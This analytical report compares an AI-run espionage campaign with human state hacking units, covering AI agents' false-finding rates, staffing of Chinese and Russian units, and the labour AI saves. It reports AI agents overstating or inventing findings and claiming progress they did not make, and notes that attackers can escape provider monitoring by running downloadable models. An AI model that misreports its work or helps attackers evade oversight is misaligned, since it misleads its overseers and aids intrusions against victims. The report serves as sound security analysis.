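Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. The five AI systems in the table submitted 41 findings, of which 27 (66 percent) were valid. Three more systems found nothing. Claude Code and the MAPTA framework refused the task, and the third system stalled during reconnaissance. ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models as the two that refused, but Lin and colleagues saw no refusals from it, so the software and prompts around a model can determine whether it refuses.

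If each check took five minutes, confirming one true finding would take about 6 minutes with the better version of ARTEMIS, about 9 with the GPT-5 version, and just over 5 with a professional. At these rates, a small team could handle the false findings. But the rates cover only finished submissions, after ARTEMIS had filtered its own output. In a real intrusion the AI also makes claims along the way, and a false one can waste hours if later steps build on it.

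One of ARTEMIS's mistakes closely resembles the bad credentials in GTG-1002. ARTEMIS tried default passwords on a website and reported that it had logged in because it received the code "200 OK", which means that the server delivered a page successfully. The site had rejected the passwords and returned ARTEMIS to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. An AI can therefore report credentials that don't work by misreading real output rather than inventing them.

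The trial had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests, and the team that built ARTEMIS also designed the scoring, which rewarded technically difficult findings. The difference between 82 and 55 percent is only three findings.

### Whether false findings have fallen

False findings have probably become less common for the best systems, although most of the newer evidence concerns finding software flaws, which is only one part of an intrusion. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the published results. In mid-2025, companies that received 886 reports from the AI system XBOW judged 72 percent of them to be genuine. In May 2026, reviewers confirmed 90.6 percent of 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. In October 2026, the figure was 94.5 percent on one production codebase for a system running DeepSeek V4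 Pro, which anyone can download.

Progress was less steady than these three figures suggest. The same survey includes an agent that reached 94 percent precision in May 2025 and another, for Android apps, that reached 97 percent that August. The best precision has hardly changed since then, but AI now achieves it on more difficult code. Mythos Preview was searching software that experts had examined for years.

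Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the breakdown behind the 90.6 percent. Mythos Preview had rated all 1,752 findings as high or critical in severity, and outside security firms checked most of them. Of the 1,752, 165 were false and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. The other 493 were real flaws whose severity the reviewers did not confirm. Overrating was three times as common as false findings, which recalls Anthropic's description of Claude in GTG-1002 as frequently overstating and occasionally fabricating. Reviewers confirmed that the flaw existed in 91 percent of the findings but that it was also as serious as rated in only 62 percent, so the model's reliability depends on which of these an attacker needs to know.

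Outsiders have questioned these numbers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, doubted a later Anthropic figure of 91.4 percent because the public ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That is a reason for caution, but a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first.

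A rate above 90 percent is harder to reconcile with the experience of Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used program curl. According to VulnCheck, Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl. Three were false, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) adds that the real vulnerability had low severity. One real vulnerability in five findings matches the pessimistic case in the illustration above.

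Five findings are very few, but there is also a general reason to expect a smaller share of true findings in well-kept software. Suppose a model flags 90 percent of real flaws and 10 percent of harmless passages that look suspicious. In code with 100 of each, it reports 90 true findings and 10 false ones, so 90 percent of its claims are true. If earlier reviewers have left only 5 real flaws, it reports 4 or 5 true findings and still 10 false ones, and the share drops to about 31 percent. The model judges code equally well in both cases, but in the second, almost three times as many claims must be checked for each true finding. An attacker would face the same problem on a well-defended network, so a rate measured on poorly defended targets is weak evidence about the well-defended ones that state units are often told to enter.

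Without such checks, false claims remained common in 2026. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested leading models on individual functions, which are short units of code, and found false-positive rates of 15 to 46 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 called 65 percent of all samples vulnerable. The researchers were promoting their own specialised model, which did better. In a document quoted by Axios, Cisco called frontier models' claims "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Cisco got better results by making the systems state claims in a checkable form and then verify them.

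Automatic verification also seems to help in attacks on networks. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) ran nine models against a laboratory network with many planted weaknesses. His software used a simple check and accepted a cracked password only after a login with it succeeded. With the software's controls, between 90 and 97 percent of findings were correct, while models working without the software produced 3.2 times as many false positives. However, dos Santos was testing his own tool, and the planted weaknesses raise the share of correct findings.

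False claims are therefore an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks mainly where a person still has to check them, as with claims about the value of a stolen document.

### Failed intrusions

If "a handful" means three to five, GTG-1002 got into 10 to 17 percent of its roughly 30 targets. This range gives a sense of scale but isn't a precise success rate.

The thirty targets differed, but the success rate counts each one once, however well it was defended. Anthropic also interrupted the campaign by banning accounts, so the rate treats an attack that was a day from succeeding the same as one the operators had abandoned. If ten of the thirty attacks were still in progress, three to five successes would be 15 to 25 percent of the twenty completed attempts. With so few targets, four successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 5 and 30 percent, even if the thirty had been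 a random sample of similar targets.

There is no human rate to compare it with either, because state units do not publish their failures. In the university trial, all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system. But they started with valid accounts and had thousands of machines to choose from, whereas GTG-1002 had to get into particular organisations from outside.

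That trial suggests one way such attacks fail. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take over Windows machines through a remote-control page that required no login. ARTEMIS, which could not operate graphical interfaces well, reported some minor misconfigurations of the same page and moved on. Lin and colleagues then gave it hints about this flaw and three others it had missed, and it found each at least once. Its main difficulty was noticing flaws, since it could usually exploit them once given a hint. In another case, working without a graphical interface helped. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals had exploited, because the professionals' browsers refused to load its outdated page and ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that ignored the problem.

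Newer agents still miss many flaws. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several agents, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three practice applications with 108 known flaws. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a security testing company. No configuration found every flaw in a single run. When the researchers pooled three runs, one system nearly doubled the share of flaws it found and stayed fairly precise, while another accumulated so many false findings that its overall score fell. An attacker can therefore miss fewer flaws by running an agent several times, but may have more false findings to check.

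False claims and failure also tend to occur together. In tests on hacking puzzles, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) recorded false or unjustified statements in about 95 percent of failed runs and 48 percent of successful ones. It is unclear which causes which. A false belief can lead an agent into a dead end, but an agent already stuck may start inventing progress. The figure for successful runs also means that agents can often make such statements and still finish the job.

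### Exposure

Human state hackers make security mistakes too. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant reported that members of a Chinese military unit had logged in to Facebook and Twitter from the same infrastructure they used for attacks. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague, where they had parked a car full of Wi-Fi hacking equipment beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. One had kept a receipt for a taxi from a street next to their service's barracks to a Moscow airport. GTG-1002's operators gave investigators a similar clue by keeping Chinese office hours.

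AI agents can't be exposed by lunch breaks or taxi receipts, as human hackers can, but they make other mistakes. *StealthBench* (2026) sorts the security failures of hacking agents into six kinds, including sending stolen passwords to the wrong places, leaving the name of a hacking tool in requests to the target, and triggering alarms with too many similar requests. No victim has published its logs, so it is unknown how often GTG-1002's agents made such mistakes. ARTEMIS's second place in the university trial doesn't show whether it could have stayed hidden, because the IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked.

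GTG-1002 was exposed because it depended on a supplier, Anthropic, that could read its activity. Anthropic could connect activity against many organisations and cut off the accounts, whereas a victim that discovers an intruder sees only its own network and can close one way in.

A unit that writes its own tools, or runs a downloaded model on its own machines, has no supplier watching it. It still has to hide from its victims and from whoever hosts its servers. Suspected Chinese operators showed the risk of exposure when they left their files open in Hong Kong.

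Downloadable models are also usually weaker than closed ones. Lbath and colleagues found that they took about eight months to match closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks. With that delay, a unit running its own model in September 2025 would have had roughly the abilities of closed models from the beginning of the year. According to Klein, attackers at that time were still copying text between a chatbot and their tools. GTG-1002 may have accepted the risk of being watched because downloadable models were not yet good enough.

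By late 2026, a state unit with the hardware and staff to run a downloadable model could avoid the provider monitoring that ended GTG-1002's use of Claude, while giving up much less capability than before. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, developed complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, against 14 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview.

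## What state units needed in people, time and money

State hacking units do not publish staff lists or budgets. Outsiders learn about them from companies that investigated break-ins, prosecutors and one large leak, and each source covers a different part of the work. Four cases are detailed enough to be useful: a Chinese army unit, two Russian military intelligence units, a Chinese contractor, and the Russian operation against customers of the software company SolarWinds. They give some idea of how many people such work took and for how long, which the account of GTG-1002 does not.

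### Unit 61398

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) is the fullest public account of a single unit. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims, had found a group it called APT1 in the networks of 141 organisations since 2006. It traced the intruders to Shanghai and concluded that they were Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, part of its signals intelligence department.

Mandiant estimated from the size of the unit's buildings that it had hundreds or perhaps thousands of staff. The main building had 12 storeys and 130,663 square feet, which the company thought was enough for about 2,000 people. That allows only 65 square feet (6 square metres) each. At 150 square feet each, the building would hold about 870. The unit had other buildings, some larger, so the total could still have been in the thousands. But the unit also ran a logistics section, a clinic and a kindergarten, so some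 of its staff probably never accessed a victim's network.

Mandiant estimated the number of hackers from the group's command servers, which pass orders to malware on victims' machines. It confirmed 937 of these servers in two years and inferred that the group had at least dozens of operators and potentially hundreds. It reasoned that the group also needed linguists, malware authors, researchers, IT staff, and industry experts who could turn an official's request into a task for a hacker, though it did not observe most of these people. It found good evidence of full-time programmers, who had released new versions of one family of backdoors for more than six years and kept the code in folders named "work".

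The unit stayed in a victim's network for an average of 356 days, based on the 91 victims for which Mandiant could measure this. In one case it stayed for four years and ten months. If the average held for all 141 victims over about seven years, the unit would have had access to roughly 20 networks at any one time (141 × 356 days ÷ 2,555 days). It broke into the networks of at least 17 new victims in January 2011 alone. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months, or about 21 gigabytes a day.

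People did much of this by hand. They usually typed commands one at a time, though they sometimes used short scripts. They also pasted coded orders into web pages for the malware to read. One operator returned to the same machine once a week for four weeks to collect the latest email. When the recipient of a phishing message replied that it might not be genuine, somebody in the group wrote back "It's legit" within 20 minutes.

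Mandiant treats its figures as lower bounds because it saw only some of the victims, and much of the evidence had disappeared before it arrived. The length of access also does not measure labour, since the unit did not work in each network every day. Mandiant identified the group as Unit 61398 based on location, language and mission. It conceded that a second well-resourced organisation could have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates, but considered this unlikely.

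### The Russian officers charged in 2018

The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018) charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over hacking during the 2016 presidential election. Their main targets were the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which supports its candidates for the House of Representatives, and Hillary Clinton's campaign. The Special Counsel's Office presented the indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one describes the operation person by person, with ranks, job titles, dates and even individual web searches.

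| Part of the GRU | Work | Officers charged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 26165, command | Commands the unit | 1 |
| Unit 26165, intrusion department | Sends phishing emails, breaks into networks | 4 |
| Unit 26165, malware department | Builds, tests and monitors malware | 4 |
| Unit 74455, command | Commands the unit | 1 |
| Unit 74455, infrastructure department | Runs servers and social media accounts | 1 |
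| Unit 74455, department not given | Breaks into election authorities and a supplier | 1 |

The departments are a poor guide to how many of the twelve officers did tactical work, because six commanded or supervised. Four carried out intrusions or monitored victims' machines, and two developed or tested malware, though one of the developers also logged in to watch victims' screens.

The speed of the work varied. On 19 March 2016 an officer sent the chairman of the Clinton campaign a fake security warning from Google, and two days later the group had more than 50,000 of his emails. A DCCC employee received a similar message on 6 April and typed in her password. The officers used the password to enter the DCCC's network on 12 April. There they captured the credentials of a colleague who also had access to the DNC's network, which they entered on 18 April. By 22 April, 16 days after the email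 to the employee, they were compressing gigabytes of the DNC's files.

In between, officers had to monitor their targets. On 14 April they followed one employee's typing and screen over eight hours. On 20 June they spent more than seven hours trying and failing to reconnect to malware that the DCCC's security company had disabled. They also had to learn on the job. While the group was stealing email from the DNC's mail server, an officer who had hacked for the unit since about 2010 was looking up the commands for managing that kind of server.

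According to the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, the officers laundered the equivalent of more than $95,000, mostly in bitcoin, to pay for servers, web addresses and other infrastructure. That sum excludes salaries, training and the years of work behind the malware. Assuming each of the twelve officers cost $30,000 a year, together they would have cost about $240,000 for the eight months from March to November.

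The full staff was also larger than the twelve. The indictment refers to others whom prosecutors had not identified and so could not charge. None of the twelve is a translator or an analyst, although somebody had to choose what to publish from tens of thousands of English documents. The unit may have been short of linguists. Before the officers posted their first message as "Guccifer 2.0", an invented Romanian hacker, they searched online for some of the English phrases they then used.

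### i-Soon

In February 2024 an unknown person published more than 570 files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign organisations for Chinese government clients. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, analysed them in *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024). In one file, a sales presentation, i-Soon promises clients hacking teams with more than 70 people: a security research team, three penetration teams and a support team. The BfV thinks the researchers probably did the reconnaissance, the penetration teams broke in and took the data, and the support team dealt with technical problems.

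The figure of 70 hackers is doubtful. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, by the French security company HarfangLab, puts the entire firm at roughly 70 employees, and two of its three subsidiaries seem to have consisted mostly of sales and technical support staff. The two figures may come from different years, but it is at least as likely that the salespeople counted every employee as a hacker, in which case the real number was well below 70.

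Leaked employee lists show that most of the company's staff had vocational qualifications. Wages were low and stagnant, according to BfV, and the company had trouble finding qualified people, so it tried to recruit students through universities and hacking competitions. KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes a long chat in which the founders repeatedly discussed weak sales and the need for more staff.

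The prices were low too. Tech Newsday's *Leaked documents may show the inside of China's hacking strategy* reports that i-Soon earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's Ministry of Economy and less for data from other ministries. Assuming an employee cost the company $1,500 a month, $55,000 would pay for about 37 months of work, or three people for a year. The actual labour may have been much less or somewhat more. i-Soon sometimes broke in before it had a buyer, so its sales also had to cover the cost of stealing data nobody bought. For example, clients weren't interested in the material it offered about NATO's Secretary General.

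Many of the buyers were local offices. Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* lists state security units in Yunnan and Hubei provinces among the clients. It also describes a contract for a police bureau in Xinjiang, in which i-Soon offered data on Uyghurs, taken from the postal services of Afghanistan and Pakistan.

HarfangLab calls i-Soon's operations "crude". The company's hackers relied mainly on phishing, it apparently could not develop exploits, and it seems to have bought some of its malware from partners. Yet by its own records, it spent ten years collecting data from ministries, armed forces and telephone companies across Asia and beyond. Some of those claims may be sales talk, and it is unclear whether i-Soon broke into some of the listed targets or only considered trying.

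i-Soon's main products were programs for handling stolen data, including one that searched a victim's email, mapped who wrote to whom and used machine learning to sort the messages. HarfangLab's analysts infer that i-Soon and its clients had more material than they could read. If they are right, the contractor was shorter of people to read and sort files than of people to steal them, and an AI that sorts stolen files could help it more than one that breaks in.

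i-Soon also sold software that scanned machines and tried known attacks on them automatically, which HarfangLab thinks was built from open-source tools. An ordinary human team in the early 2020s therefore already had a good deal of automation, and its speed and output are not those of people working by hand.

The leak is probably genuine. i-Soon's employees did not dispute the files when the Associated Press questioned them. The security company KELA reports that researchers could link i-Soon to two Chinese hacking campaigns already known from other evidence. HarfangLab found no sign of tampering but could not rule it out, and whoever published the files also decided what to leave out.

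### SolarWinds

The largest staff estimate for any single operation, the SolarWinds hack, has the least evidence behind it. In 2020, Russian hackers hid a backdoor in an update to network-management software made by SolarWinds, a company in Texas. Up to 18,000 customers received the update. The hackers used it to go further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies, according to a later White House count. The American government attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The hackers belonged to Midnight Blizzard, the group later linked to the hotel Wi-Fi attacks.

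According to SolarWinds' own timeline, the intruders were in its network by September 2019 and spent that autumn testing whether they could alter its software unnoticed. They inserted a backdoor in February 2020. The security company FireEye discovered it that December, about 15 months after the first known entry.

In February 2021 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the company estimated more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the attacks. The main reason to doubt this figure is that Microsoft never published its method. The backdoor had about 4,000 lines of code, which a few good programmers could write. Smith may have been counting everyone who worked on later malware, servers, individual victims and stolen data, but he didn't say so. Microsoft also had a reason to emphasise the size of the operation, because the hackers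 had entered its network and viewed some of its source code.

Smith's figure of 1,000 engineers would mean nine for each of the about 110 organisations that suffered the deeper intrusions. A rough calculation gives a smaller number. If teams of five each worked through five victims in the nine months after the update went out, the work would take 22 teams, or 110 people, plus those who built the backdoor and ran the servers. These assumptions are guesses, but they show that the public facts are compatible with a workforce in the low hundreds, so Smith's figure is best treated as one company's impression.

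### How much of a unit does tactical work

None of these sources contains a full staff breakdown, so any estimate has to combine incomplete counts.

Four of the twelve GRU officers, or 33 percent, mainly did tactical work. Counting the developer who also watched victims' screens raises that to 42 percent. At i-Soon, three of the five advertised teams were penetration teams. If all five were the same size and the company employed nobody else, 60 percent of the staff did tactical work. If the five teams made up only half the company, the share would be 30 percent. For Unit 61398, Mandiant's wide ranges allow both 10 percent (100 operators in a staff of 1,000) and 40 percent (200 in a staff of 500).

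About 30 percent is a reasonable central estimate, but anything from 10 to 60 percent is possible. The split of the remaining 70 percent is mostly judgement.

| Work | Rough share of staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical work | 30% | The three counts above |
| Building tools, finding flaws | 20% | The GRU's malware department, Unit 61398's full-time programmers |
| Running infrastructure | 10% | The GRU's infrastructure department, Unit 61398's servers |
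| Analysing and translating data | 20% | i-Soon's difficulty with stolen data, Mandiant's reasoning about linguists |
| Management, sales, administration | 20% | Six supervisors among the twelve officers, i-Soon's sales offices |

Estimates of the tactical share can be too high or too low. Hackers leave traces and commanders' names are known, so an indictment tends to miss the analysts and make the share look too high. An estimate based on a building includes people who have nothing to do with hacking, which makes the share look too low. Outsourcing also changes the figure. i-Soon bought malware from other firms, so the people who wrote it were not among its own staff. A unit that bought all its tools and handed over all its data unread would consist almost entirely of operators and managers.

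The share matters because Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent may cover only the tactical part of the work.

### Why states struggle to build a cyber force

A headcount also leaves out much of what makes a unit effective. In his book *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, says a military cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He argues that people matter most, and that a force needs many people besides hackers, including developers, testers, system administrators, analysts, linguists and lawyers. They are hard to recruit and keep, and i-Soon had trouble doing both even with modest requirements.

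Smeets thinks public debate gives too much weight to zero-days, since attackers can often get in by phishing or through flaws that the vendor has fixed but the victim has not patched. i-Soon's record fits this view. In one leaked conversation that HarfangLab analysed, its chief executive discussed flaws that contestants had demonstrated at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition. The participants expected the Ministry of Public Security to pass the flaws to favoured provinces. i-Soon had no exploit developers, and the participants recognised that turning a demonstration into a reliable exploit takes resources, so they decided to wait until finished exploits spread.

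Somebody has to maintain an intruder's tools, the programs used after getting in, as victims' systems and defences change. Mandiant documented 42 backdoor families that Unit 61398 used and that did not appear to be publicly available.

A unit's infrastructure includes the servers it runs operations from and the systems it trains and rehearses on. The GRU officers needed both. On 19 April 2016 they set up and tested a relay computer abroad to hide the connection between their malware and their control server, and the next day they switched the malware to the relay. They used hundreds of email accounts to disguise their purchases, in some cases a new one for each payment.

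The last requirement, organisation, is largely about getting these parts to work together. Smeets points to a conflict between intelligence agencies, which want to keep their access secret as long as possible, and military commanders, who may want to use it for disruption, which would reveal it. The GRU divided its operation against the Democrats between units. Unit 26165 did most of the stealing, and Unit 74455 helped publish the stolen material.

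Dozens of states have announced military cyber commands, but Smeets finds that few have shown they can carry out significant operations. States can buy the components of a cyber command, but money doesn't make those components work together. Allies are reluctant to share exploits and tools because these may stop working once defenders see them. Smeets studies military forces that aim to cause effects such as disruption, which is harder in some respects than spying. A unit that only steals data can manage with less, as i-Soon did.

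### RAND's levels and the four cases

RAND's operational capacity levels describe what an attacker could put into a single operation, not the size of a whole organisation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One capable individual | Days | Up to $1,000 | Amateur |
| OC2 | One capable individual | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional working alone |
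| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate |
| OC4 | A hundred, with varied expertise | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state institution, standard operation |
| OC5 | A thousand, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top state institution, highest priority |

The levels also differ in what the attacker already has. An OC1 attacker starts with no infrastructure, while attackers at OC4 and above can use state resources such as legal protection and the interception of communications.

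Placing the cases on this scale means dividing an organisation's staff among its operations. Unit 61398 may have had a thousand people. If 500 of them worked on the 20 or so networks the unit had access to at a time, each network had about 25 people, which falls between OC3 and OC4. The true number per network was probably lower, because Mandiant saw only a fraction of the victims.

The 2016 GRU operation used at least twelve people for at least eight months. Its known spending on infrastructure, plus the assumed salaries, comes to about $335,000, which is within OC3. The officers' existing malware and the Russian state's protection put them closer to OC4. i-Soon's theft from the Vietnamese ministry falls between OC2 and OC3 on price, even if three people spent a year on it. SolarWinds is the only one of the four that could be OC5, and only if Smith's estimate is roughly right. With a workforce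 in the low hundreds, it would be a large OC4 operation.

State hackers therefore often use far fewer resources on a target than RAND's two state levels allow. The levels describe what an attacker could commit, and few targets need the maximum. Matching an ordinary state operation is thus a very different achievement from matching a state's full capacity.

Budget is the least reliable of the three measures. RAND's OC4 allows $100,000 per person per year, or $10 million for a hundred people. At the wage assumed for i-Soon, a hundred people would cost $1.8 million a year. Dollar thresholds therefore make operations in low-wage countries look less capable than they are, and comparing people and months is fairer.

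### How fast human intruders work

The documented state cases are old, and intruders have become faster. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move to another machine after first getting into a network. In its *2026 Global Threat Report*, the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

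A person can't read the output of a scan, choose a machine and type a password in 27 seconds, so the fastest cases presumably involved scripts prepared in advance. Some intruders in 2025 also used AI. The figures describe attacks that people directed with whatever software they had, so they don't cleanly measure unaided human speed. The average also leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine.

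The speed of state groups is harder to measure. The GRU officers took six days to get from the DCCC's network to the DNC's, but that was a move between two organisations, and they may have reached a second DCCC machine much sooner. They also had to wait for a particular employee to type a password, and more skill would not have shortened that wait.

The other common measure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before somebody notices. *M-Trends 2026*, published by Google, which now owns Mandiant, gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Ransomware groups pull this figure down because they announce themselves, whereas spies try to stay in the network. Unit 61398's average of 356 days isn't directly comparable, because it is a mean and counts how long the unit kept its access, whether or not the victim had noticed. The two measures differ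 by months in the DNC's case. The committee knew by about May 2016 that somebody had broken in and had a security company removing the intruders by June, but one copy of the GRU's malware stayed on its network until October.

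## The campaigns and the units compared

Anthropic watched the AI in the GTG-1002 campaign work for a few weeks but learned little about the people behind it. Mandiant, American prosecutors and the leaked i-Soon files revealed a good deal about the people in the state units, but rarely how long any one step took them. In the table below, "reported" means an investigator or prosecutor stated the fact directly, "inferred" means somebody estimated it from other evidence, and "unknown" means no public source gives it.

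| | GTG-1002 | State units |
|---|---|---|
| People | Unknown: more than one operator, no headcount | Inferred: hundreds or thousands in Unit 61398 |
| Targets at once | Reported: roughly 30 in all, several at the same time | Inferred: access to about 20 networks at a time for Unit 61398 |
| Hours per step | Reported: 1 to 4 for exploitation, 2 to 6 for database theft | Unknown for the same steps |
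| Tools | Reported: mostly open source, joined by a custom framework | Reported: 42 backdoor families in Unit 61398 that were apparently not public |
| Stealth | Unknown inside victims' networks, though Anthropic noticed within two weeks | Reported: about 15 months before anyone discovered the SolarWinds hackers |
| Length of access | Unknown | Reported: 356 days on average for Unit 61398 |
| Errors | Reported: overstated findings, some invented data, mostly failed attempts, but no rates | Unknown: units do not publish their failures |
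| Supervision | Inferred: four to six critical human decisions per target | Unknown: no count of approvals per target |

No single unit had everything in the right-hand column. i-Soon, for example, would look much worse there than Unit 61398 or the SolarWinds hackers.

### Where the AI campaign did better and worse

GTG-1002's clearest advantage was that it could keep many attacks going at once with a few approvals. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, an analysis on an American national security law site, describes this tempo as the only novel part of the campaign and the tools as relatively unsophisticated.

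Claude may not have completed individual steps much faster than a skilled person would. Analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy write in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo on the disclosure, that human operators take hours or days to complete an operation. They give no timings for particular tasks, but Claude took one to four hours for an exploitation, which overlaps with the low end of that range. If Claude's steps were not much faster, most of the saving came from running attacks in parallel without a skilled person operating each one.

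Whether this made GTG-1002 more productive than a human unit depends on how many operators it had, which is unknown. VentureBeat, which interviewed Anthropic's Jacob Klein, reported that GTG-1002 breached four organisations. The campaign lasted less than a month. Unit 61398 broke into at least 17 new networks in January 2011. If Unit 61398 had fifty operators, that was about one new victim for every three operators. GTG-1002 would have matched that rate with twelve operators. With three, it would have breached about four times as many organisations per operator. The comparison would be rough even if the headcount were known, because the victims in 2011 may have had weaker defences.

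GTG-1002 did roughly the same range of work as a state unit. Claude followed the same steps as a human team, from finding a way in to sorting the stolen files, and the operators chose the kinds of organisation that Chinese units usually attack. Just Security's analysis compares the campaign to China's large market of state-affiliated hackers, who operate essentially as businesses, attacking broadly and selling what they steal. i-Soon was one such business, and a company like that would naturally want to cut its labour costs.

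GTG-1002 falls furthest short of state hacking units in staying hidden. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, a column on the national security site Lawfare, calls the campaign "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful". He cites no evidence from victims' networks, so "noisy" is an expert's impression. Laboratory tests provide some support for it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

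In an earlier column, *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, Uren (2025) argued that an AI that makes mistakes is still worth using for a group that can move on to another victim, such as a ransomware gang or a state unit stealing industrial secrets. An agency with one irreplaceable target can't risk those mistakes. "There's only one Vladimir Putin, for example," he wrote. He therefore expected China and North Korea to adopt automated hacking sooner than Western agencies. He also thought that GTG-1002 looked more like a research project than a regular intelligence operation. If he is right, the group may have accepted failures that a working unit would not, and its success rate understates what the same people could have done with a mature system.

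Uren contrasts GTG-1002 with SilkParasite, a group the security company Bitdefender described in August 2026 and linked to China with medium confidence. SilkParasite spied on governments in Central Asia using seven families of remote-access malware, five of them previously undocumented. It changed its servers, encryption keys and file names between deployments to make its operations hard to connect. Bitdefender found signs that the group had written the malware with AI, including leftover test functions and two programs in different languages that seemed to follow the same design. GTG-1002 let AI do the hacking, whereas SilkParasite used AI to do more of its usual careful work. Nobody would describe SilkParasite's operations as 80 or 90 percent automated, but an espionage unit that needs to stay hidden may well prefer its approach.

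### The argument for equivalence

Anthropic's claim that attackers can use AI to do the work of whole teams falls short of saying that AI can do the work of a state unit. To get from GTG-1002 to that conclusion, an argument would need three premises:

- The AI did most of the tactical work.
- Tactical work is most of what a state unit does.
- The results were as good as a state unit's.

The evidence is good enough to accept that the AI did most of the tactical work, although the figure of 80 to 90 percent is only an estimate. Suppose Claude did 85 percent of the hands-on work that Anthropic could see. Its true share would be below half only if people did more than 70 units of work that Anthropic could not see for every 85 units that it saw Claude do. That is possible, but nothing in the published accounts suggests it.

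Tactical work is probably not most of what a unit does. Incomplete staff counts for the GRU, i-Soon and Unit 61398 suggest a share of about 30 percent, with a range of 10 to 60 percent. Uren describes the work left to GTG-1002's operators as management-level decisions, such as accepting risk and setting priorities for intelligence collection. Those decisions take few hours, but a state also pays for tool-building, servers, translation and analysis.

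The argument's premise might hold if "unit" meant only the team that breaks in, because tactical work could then be 90 percent of the labour. But the conclusion would then apply only to that team's work, not to the work of the whole state unit.

How the results compare depends on which state operation they are measured against. Four successes in thirty attempts, using familiar techniques, might have satisfied i-Soon's customers but would look modest beside the SolarWinds operation. A closer comparison would require knowing the value of the stolen data and the strength of the victims' defences, neither of which is public.

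Outside analysts have had trouble with this gap. IAPS says in one place that the campaign attacked "well-defended targets" and in another that it exploited existing gaps "such as unpatched systems or default passwords". Both could be true if the attackers got in through a neglected server at an otherwise well-defended organisation. Woodward and Rogoyski make the more modest claim that AI helps attackers exploit existing weaknesses on a larger scale but does not yet get them in where basic security is sound.

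Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that AI did most of a unit's work. The unit would still produce nothing if nobody could translate the stolen documents or replace a blocked server.

### How much labour the AI saves

The size of the saving follows from two shares. Let f be the tactical share of a unit's labour and a the share of that tactical work that AI does. AI then does af of all the labour, and people do the rest:

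- staff needed for the same output = 1 − af
- gain in output per person = 1 ÷ (1 − af)

If a unit did only tactical work (f = 1), Anthropic's range of 80 to 90 percent would imply a gain of 5 to 10 times. The gain is smaller if the unit also does other work. With a at 0.85, the middle of Anthropic's range, a unit whose labour is 90 percent tactical still needs 23.5 percent of its staff, a gain of about 4.3 times. If tactical work is half the labour, the unit needs 57.5 percent of its staff and the gain is about 1.7 times.

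If tactical work is 30 percent of the labour, as the staff counts suggest, the gain is only about 1.3 times. A better model would not help much, because even if AI did all the tactical work, the other 70 percent of the labour would remain and the gain would be 1.4 times. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer engineering, by which the parts of a job that are not sped up limit the overall gain.

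The gain is smaller still because people have to spend some of the saved time checking the AI's claims. If checking uses a share c of the saved labour, the gain becomes 1 ÷ (1 − af(1 − c)). The table uses a = 0.85, and its last column assumes c = 0.2.

| Tactical share of labour (f) | Gain without checking | Gain with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.67 | 3.13 |
| 90% | 4.26 | 2.58 |
| 50% | 1.74 | 1.52 |
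| 30% | 1.34 | 1.26 |

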